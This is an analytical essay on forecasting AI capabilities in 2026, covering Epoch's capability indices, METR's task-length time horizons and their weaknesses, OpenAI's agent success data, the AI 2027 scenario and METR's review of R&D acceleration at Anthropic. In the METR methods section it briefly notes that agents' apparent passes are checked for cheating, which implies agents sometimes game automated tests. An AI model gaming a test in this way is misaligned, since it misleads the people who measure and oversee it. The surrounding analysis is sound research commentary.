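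Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so they could secure their software, may have been further ahead of trend in cyber capabilities than in general capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put it about seven months ahead of the trend on the Cyber ECI, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Judging by outside estimates reported in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it may have been no higher than the trend on the general index. This comparison is only suggestive, because Epoch AI had not published a general score for Mythos and the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's own version of the index.

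Even on cybersecurity tests, saturation hid part of Mythos's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Many of the first comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, and some used an early, weaker version of Mythos. The gap became clear on newer, harder tests. The highest achievable score can be hard to identify. In ExploitGym, a model tries to run its own code by exploiting each of 898 real software flaws, but the benchmark's designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score.

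The Cyber ECI mostly measures how well a model exploits flaws. An attacker also has to discover them, but Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code. Epoch AI also scales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. A sudden jump like that of Mythos remains visible, but forecasters can't use the index to tell whether hacking has improved faster than other skills over several years. The water regulator would still need the break-in scores for that.

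Training models for the tests, which critics of benchmarks often worry about, seems to have distorted the index only slightly so far. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities twice, once from nine recent benchmarks that leading developers report and once from ten that they don't. The estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, which is less than three months of progress, and the difference could be due to chance.

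### When a benchmark changes version

A forecast that covers several years often has to join results from old and new versions of a test. Costa examined seven systems that METR had measured with versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time horizon test, and fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = a + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

where a is a constant. If the new version had simply multiplied every result by the same factor, the slope would be 1. With a slope of 1.206, a time horizon that doubles every seven months on the old version doubles every 5.8 months on the new one, although the models are the same. A forecaster who added new results to an old series could mistake this for faster progress. The 95% interval for the slope, 1.02 to 1.39, allows anything from almost no effect to a doubling time of five months.

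Costa's other comparison shows that the answer can depend on how the scores are expressed. It covers six systems tested on both MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 when scores were expressed as percentages, but 0.98, close to 1, when they were expressed as log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers). Log-odds are the natural choice for the Epoch Capabilities Index because its equation is a straight line on that scale.

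The index can treat a new version as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty and slope, which avoids assuming a simple shift. It still needs enough models with results on both versions. Costa calculates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take roughly 23 to 31 such models, assuming results as noisy and as widely spread as those in the two comparisons.

### Where compute and capability data fail to meet

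Ho and colleagues also used the index to measure the effect of training compute:

C_m = k × ln(F_m) + b

Here F_m is the model's training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, much as Whitfill and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Their estimates averaged 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, or roughly eight months of progress at the recent pace.

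With k fixed, b rose by about 0.3 units a year among the best models. At that rate, more than half of the yearly gain in capability would have happened without extra training compute. The compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, twice the threefold yearly fall that Cotra's forecast missed. But the three Llama generations gave central estimates from fourfold to 20-fold, and the full uncertainty runs from no improvement to 50-fold, so the result is compatible with a threefold fall and does little to narrow the range.

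The estimate relies on Llama because it can only use models with known compute. Few of the 62 systems in Costa's audit have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

| Data available | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and METR time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Training compute only | 1 | 35 |
| METR time horizon only | 19 | 0 |

The open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, add no data points to a curve relating compute to time horizons. Even a good fit to the seven closed systems could not separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, because compute grew and algorithms improved over the same period. A forecaster also cannot assume that the 19 missing estimates would resemble the available ones, because developers choose what to disclose and have become more secretive.

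Forecasters therefore apply the slope from open models to closed ones. The slope may well hold for closed models, but seven systems are too few to check this.

Costa's sample is weighted towards historically important systems and those with the data needed for the analysis. The audit lists four earlier releases that the sample omits. The developers may have much better data.

The capability measurements in that record also come from very few sources, with METR's time horizon programme producing 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). Costa calculates that the record is as concentrated as one with fewer than two equally large sources. The 52 results cover many models but share a set of tasks and a scoring procedure, so a flaw in either could distort all of them in the same direction. Costa does not blame METR, whose detailed documentation made the audit possible, but wants other organisations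 to run overlapping measurements. Until they do, most of the results depend on how METR chose its tasks and timed the people who attempted them.

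## METR's forecasts from task length

METR's time horizon puts tests of very different difficulty on one scale by measuring how long each task takes a skilled person. It is usually given for a 50% success rate. A time horizon of five hours is easier to picture than a score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR's chart of time horizons has become the best-known trend line in AI forecasting. In 2026, forecasts that extended the original trend were too low for the kind of software task METR uses. Agents do far worse on the everyday work of AI companies, and people disagree about how much that matters.

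### From human times to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes one of the longest in the original set, which was to write a program that matches payments arriving in different currencies and time zones. Human experts needed nearly 24 hours to write it.

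METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, it relies mainly on expert estimates.

An agent then attempts each task six to eight times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's staff check suspicious passes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

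p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's length for a human, and σ is the same function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The fit finds two numbers for each model. One is h, the time horizon at 50%, and the other is β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Turning the formula round gives the time horizon at any other success rate:

time horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

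For an 80% success rate, this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, can serve as an example. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR's first estimates were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two values imply a β of about 0.585. The chance of success on a one-hour task is then

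σ(0.585 × ln(289 / 60)) ≈ 0.71, or 71%.

The success rate on an eight-hour task is 43%. Success falls so gradually as tasks get longer that requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% cuts the time horizon by more than 90%.

The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and a model may reliably succeed at some and fail at others. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

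The fit also reduces the double counting that affects benchmark averages. METR sorts its tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks and gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a task in a family of its own, instead of 16 times.

### Seven months or four?

The familiar doubling time of about seven months comes from METR's March 2025 paper. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its test suite, removed 15 and corrected others, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It then remeasured 14 models.

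| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row doesn't change because METR kept the original estimates for the oldest models. In the second row, the doubling time falls from 5.4 months to 4.3. On the revised suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Costa measured this distortion by comparing the two versions of the suite.

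But the revision can't explain all of the acceleration, because the doubling time also shortens down the original suite's column. The choice of starting year matters more than the choice of suite. Using METR's figures, a forecaster who starts in 2019 gets a doubling time more than twice as long as one who starts in 2024.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Opus 4.5's time horizon was about five hours in November 2025. Thirteen months later, in December 2026, the two trends that forecasters most often cite would give

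Doubling every 7 months: 5 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 18 hours

Doubling every 4.3 months: 5 × 2^(13/4.3) ≈ 41 hours

The 89-day doubling time gives about 110 hours.

Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors forecast, published her own prediction for task length on 14 January 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth looked faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. She withdrew the forecast within weeks, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours.

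On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

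The next large increase came in April with Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated an early version's time horizon at 16 hours or more but gave no precise figure. As The Decoder reported, only five of METR's 228 tasks take that long, and METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In November 2026 METR released a new set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer than any in the previous suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

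| Date and model | 7-month trend | 4.3-month trend | 89-day trend | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours | about 5 hours |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 hours | 7 hours | 9 hours | about 12 hours |
| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | 8 hours | 10 hours | 14 hours | at least 16 hours |
| September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 13 hours | 25 hours | 53 hours | about a working week |

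The seven-month trend was clearly too slow. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached the task length in September that the 4.3-month trend predicted for December. Cotra's January median was also too low, and progress reached the top of her range about three months early. Her revised guess looks closer but a little high, since 40 hours in September would grow to nearly 80 by the end of December at the latest pace. The comparison is rough, because the September figure is a round number and probably depends on the new tasks.

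If that pace continued, agents would reach a one-month time horizon, or about 167 working hours, in spring 2027. Whitfill and colleagues expected that milestone in 2029 even without a slowdown in compute growth, because they extended the seven-month trend.

Cotra also questioned whether the measure still makes sense for such long tasks. A team can divide up a month-long project, whereas one person has to fix a simple bug from start to finish because every step depends on the one before. Perhaps most very long projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to work together on projects of almost any size, and the measured time horizon would rise sharply. A colleague of Cotra's suggested instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. Cotra doubted that projects would divide perfectly, since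 splitting a six-month project into pieces that people can finish without knowing the wider context might take two months.

Because of this uncertainty, Cotra kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. She saw no solid trend that ruled it out. As of November, OpenAI still described humans as central to its research, so full automation looks unlikely to happen in time, though one miss would be little evidence about whether 10% was a reasonable probability.

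METR has also tried measuring progress in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human produce the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the better value. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which human contributors spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. These two models could therefore compete with people only on small budgets, which is much less than their time horizons on software tasks would lead one to expect.

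### Too few long tasks

The most obvious weakness of the measurements is that they include few long tasks. In the revised suite, 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes over 30. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, the suite can't be used to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact, though later results make that less likely.

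METR agrees that task selection is the largest source of uncertainty. When its staff dropped the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the difference came from four machine learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts and Opus 4.5 in no more than half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

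Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. In the original suite, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate, and the January revision reduced this to 2.3 times.

The shape of the curve adds another problem, and it produces a strange result. METR took Opus 4.6's scores and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The improved scores *lowered* its time horizon from 12 hours to nine. The formula treats failure on a very easy task as almost impossible, so a few such failures force the fit to choose a shallower curve. With no tasks beyond 30 hours to hold the other end down, a shallower curve crosses 50% later. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, and it crosses sooner. (The time horizon at 80% moved the other way and almost doubled, to more than two hours.)

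METR also found a mistake in its own software, which until March 2026 included a term that flattened all the curves. Correcting this cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Using other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%.

### Uncertain human times

People had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. METR compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Single human attempts were not much better, with 80% within a factor of three.

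These errors do not cancel out, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated, and an agent that completes them gets too much credit. One attempt to correct for this reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, lowered recent models' time horizons by only 10% to 15%.

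If time horizons double every 4.3 months, a 36% cut in a time horizon estimate shifts a forecast by only about three months, or slightly less. The larger risk is that the error grows as models approach the end of the task suite, which would make the measured trend too steep.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to METR's human testers as well as its numbers. He considers the testers a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers. METR responds to questions about its testers by saying that they are skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This addresses doubts about their ability but not about how few of them there are. It also doesn't address failed attempts, which METR leaves out of the average and has not yet modelled.

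Marcus makes a more basic objection, that the time a task takes a human is a flawed measure of its difficulty for a machine. METR concedes that human time is "a very imperfect proxy". The practical defence is that it ranks models sensibly on tasks that take people from seconds to hours, and shows a trend that lasted for years. But a 40-hour task may not be hard for an agent for the same reasons that it is hard for a person.

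### Tidy tasks and coin-toss reliability

METR's tasks are much neater than most jobs. Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences: a program can score every task, no task involves other people or agents, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. He concludes that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or cause a catastrophe.

METR acknowledges that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's work. Its human testers have no background in a project, so their times are closer to a new employee's or a freelancer's than to those of somebody who knows the code. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It still defends the trend, because time horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, although they started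 from very different levels.

The tidiness of METR's tasks matters more for forecasting some dangerous capabilities than others. Breaking into a computer network is like METR's tasks in that the result is usually easy to check, but a real network has alarms and people watching it, so a careless step may end the attempt.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said that a fuller picture would take much more work. The results support Witkin's view that a single time horizon cannot describe all of an agent's abilities, but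 they are consistent with real progress on software tasks.

Critics also object to the 50% success rate, since few employers would keep somebody who failed half the time. METR answers that time horizons at 80% have grown at a very similar rate, so the choice of success rate affects the length of the time horizon much more than its trend. METR also says a time horizon at 99% would be almost impossible to measure, because it would require many more very short tasks, and a handful of faulty ones could ruin the result. For misuse, 50% may even be too strict, since an attacker can often try again.

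### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* added figures to the argument about tidy tasks, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of agents. By his reading, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks gave time horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the original *AI 2027* scenario's forecast was more than 100 times too high.

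The projections that Naam criticises convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, doubling the horizon for about every five points. Multiplying out his figures gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, both at 80% success, but these are extrapolated rather than measured. The METR chart that Naam reproduces ends at four hours, for Mythos Preview, which is still 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

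OpenAI published two reports in 2026 with the main title *Research acceleration*. In the September report, OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded at what a researcher asked, and that task length is an estimate of how long a human would take. OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. The November report gives success rates for work that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

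METR's formula can turn these percentages into approximate time horizons. The calculation below treats every task in a group as having the length at the midpoint of the group's range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), and draws METR's curve through the two points.

| OpenAI's agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
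| Implied time horizon at 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied time horizon at 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% matches Naam's, but the exact agreement is partly luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's success rates upwards to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. The check still supports his central claim that, on OpenAI's own data, reliable unaided work lasts minutes rather than hours.

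The comparison with METR is much less reliable, because the two sets of numbers measure different things. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who already knows the code, the same task will look much shorter. Naam notes that this alone could account for up to a tenfold difference, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain.

The tasks also differ, since METR gives every model the same ones while OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Within narrower categories, OpenAI found success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The average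 could therefore change if researchers delegated a different mix of work, even if the agents stayed the same.

Finally, messy data distort the time horizon most at the 80% success rate. Some requests fail however short they are, because the researcher was unclear or a tool broke. METR's tests with Opus 4.6 showed that a few failures on easy tasks can halve the 80% time horizon, and everyday work probably produces more such failures than a carefully checked benchmark. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's agents have a time horizon of about 2.2 hours, compared with a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. That gap is about 18-fold, whereas the gap at 80% is 33-fold.

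Google's number is harder to assess because Naam takes it from a chart, published by Google DeepMind when it released Gemini Argon, that covers a single period. The number is some evidence that low figures are not unique to OpenAI, but data from one period cannot show how quickly agents are improving.

Models with short time horizons can also be heavily used. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Such heavy use is probably possible because people rarely leave the agents alone. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI said then that it had built an automated "research intern" that works under human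 direction on well-defined tasks of up to a few days. An attacker could direct an agent in the same way, so a model's time horizon for unaided work may understate the uplift it provides.

Naam's most important claim for forecasting is that the gap is widening. A constant 33-fold gap would only push forecasts back by about five doublings, which take less than two years at METR's 4.3-month pace. Naam finds that the time horizon at 80% grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than the benchmark projections implied. The rough calculation also shows slow growth, from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. But the same data imply that the time horizon at 50% grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. OpenAI's agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

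The growth at 50% success is better supported than the growth at 80%, because OpenAI's October success rate of 46% is close to 50%, while the 80% figures lie far outside the two groups of tasks in the calculation. But OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. To separate this effect from better agent performance, OpenAI would have to give its newest and older agents the same sample of real requests.

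## AI 2027 and the speed of research at Anthropic

OpenAI's researchers use agents for AI research, among other work, and this research makes up much of what the agents do for them, so better agents can speed up the development of the next generation of models. *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast built on this effect, overestimated progress in 2025. In 2026 METR found evidence of the effect at Anthropic, whose models were improving about twice as fast as before even though training compute was growing no faster. METR thinks AI assistance is the main cause, but other analysts attribute more of the speedup to larger budgets.

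### How AI 2027 reached its dates

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI system that does all the programming in AI research faster and better than the best engineers. By the end of that year it has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

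"AI 2027" projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow tenfold by the end of 2027 and that the share held by OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, will rise. These projections determine how many copies of a model OpenBrain can run. The paper forecasts capability by extending METR's time horizon trend, then adds a multiplier for AI's help with research. The multiplier is the number of weeks a company would need without AI to match the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with its AI systems.

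In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 4 in March 2027. Four is modest for a company running 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, but "AI 2027" assumes that experiments would still take time and that each extra programmer would add less than the last. The multiplier reaches 25 once AI also beats the best people at deciding which experiments to run.

An example shows how much depends on this number. Suppose a superhuman coder is four years of research away at the pace of unaided people, and a superhuman researcher is four years beyond that. The multiplier starts at 1, and each year's worth of progress raises it by a fixed factor.

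| Factor | Time to the coder | Further time to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI gives no help) | 48 months | 48 months |
| 1.2 | 37 months | 18 months |
| 1.5 | 29 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 23 months | 6 weeks |

Raising the factor from 1.2 to 1.5 brings the coder forward by eight months and the researcher by almost 21 months. Both values are judgement calls, because in 2025 nobody had good measurements of the multiplier, let alone of how fast it would grow.

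### The accelerating curve

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model. The main objection concerned an assumption to which the model gave a lot of weight, that each doubling of the time horizon would take about 10% less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the whole endless series of doublings takes

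4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On this curve, the starting point hardly matters. A model with a time horizon of 15 minutes reaches 10,000 hours in 36 months, and one with a time horizon of one second takes only six months longer. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the two would take 69 and 113 months. The assumed shape of the curve therefore mattered more than how capable models already were, and the data available in 2025 were not enough to establish that shape.

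Eli Lifland, the co-author who replied, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model but defended the curve, arguing that an AI system able to do any task a person can do has, in effect, an unlimited time horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upwards if such a system is ever built. This is a reasonable argument for an eventual bend, but it doesn't establish when the bend would happen. METR's doubling times have since shortened, which is some evidence for the authors' view. Their curve was still too steep. As Naam notes, it implied that by late 2026 agents would be completing tasks that take a person several months, while the best public models had reached tasks of about a working week.

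In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated, very roughly, that the quantities they had forecast, such as benchmark scores, had advanced at 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, which moves it from March 2027 to March 2028.

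By then the forecasters had already published their December update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model had. A large part of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. But METR later dated the start of an acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, two months before the update.

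### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, its figures on training compute and headcount, and its staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The public version of the results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November.

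The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. Based on this and the other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

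The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training ended between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Anthropic's estimate when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. A forecaster who relies on public releases may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

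METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. With much less confidence, it attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. It thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and rarely makes important contributions on its own.

This was more than most forecasters, including those at METR, had expected. They reasoned that new ideas get harder to find and that progress depends on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would require a remarkable increase in some other input. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The lower end of METR's 95% interval is above that range, but METR's looser judgement just overlaps with it.

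METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various tasks by 2027. At Anthropic, the pace of progress roughly doubled while AI was still mostly an assistant.

Mowshowitz considers the result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The comparison needs a conversion, because the scenario's multiplier applies only to algorithms, whereas METR measured the growth of capability from all causes. Suppose better algorithms supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, then its help alone raised the overall pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old one, and the multiplier m follows from

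0.5 + 0.5 × m = 1.72

which gives m ≈ 2.4. The scenario had 1.5 in early 2026 and 4 in March 2027, so by this calculation the speed-up is close to schedule rather than ahead of it. That is still surprising for a scenario whose other quantities ran at 65% of the predicted pace a year earlier.

### What a forecast from compute alone would miss

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, a forecast based only on compute gives the same date whether or not research speeds up. In the water regulator's case, the dangerous model needed ten times the compute of the largest run so far.

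| What the forecaster counts | Time until the break-in |
|---|---|
| Training compute, growing fivefold a year | 17 months |
| Algorithmic progress of threefold a year as well | 10 months |
| Capability growing 1.9 times as fast as that | 5 months |

The last row assumes that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as in Ho and colleagues' equation, and that hacking ability improves as fast as the index. Assuming a constant rate of algorithmic progress, as in Cotra's 2020 model, corrects only the first error. Evidence from Anthropic supports Davidson's revision, which allowed the rate to rise.

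The same assumptions imply that Anthropic's methods now improve by a factor of about 34 a year instead of three. The jump could be real, but its size is a good reason to check the measurement.

### Checking the measurement

Outsiders can check very little of METR's report, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so an unredacted report would not necessarily settle the question.

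Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. These are real drawbacks of openness, but they apply more to research methods than to totals such as how much compute went to experiments. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and notes that OpenAI has published much more about its research.

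Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's published estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

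Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that starts behind and ends in front must have improved faster than the frontier. The pace of the frontier matters more to the regulator than the pace of any one company. At 1.4 times the old pace, the break-in is about seven months away instead of five.

Part of the doubling may also be a return to normal, since METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. Reasoning models, which Epoch AI links to the industry's earlier acceleration, are a less likely explanation because they arrived during METR's baseline period, so the baseline already includes much of their effect.

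The index also consists mainly of tasks that a program or another model can mark. AI systems can practise such tasks extensively during training, so scores may rise faster than usefulness on work without a clear right answer. This is consistent with the data from OpenAI's researchers, which show slow improvement in reliability on everyday research tasks. However, METR also says that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. It is easy to check whether an AI system has broken into a network, so the doubling is more relevant to that danger than to, say, disinformation campaigns.

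### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's own staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR treats the answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and individual productivity gains are not the same as faster progress by the company.

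METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, objecting to its sample size, its coarse answer options and the way it framed the questions. METR also noted that people are poorly calibrated when they estimate such gains. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but it thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain.

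A formula by Greenblatt shows why even a true 12-fold gain would not make research 12 times as fast:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

Here L is research labour, human or AI, and E is the compute available for research, including experiments. Researchers with no compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. If E stays the same, 12 times the labour raises software progress only 3.9-fold, and a doubling requires 3.5 times the labour. The staff's answers could therefore be more than three times too high and still be consistent with a doubling of software progress. This makes METR's result more believable, but the polls cannot confirm it because they would fit a wide range of speed-ups.

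### Better tools or bigger budgets?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments could still have grown faster. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it probably did. If AI made researchers several times as productive, they would have many more ideas to test, and Anthropic would have a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration from about 80% to less than half.

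Greenblatt's formula gives a similar answer. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their joint effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. If METR's 80% is really this joint effect, AI labour contributed 55% of that 80%, or 44% of the acceleration.

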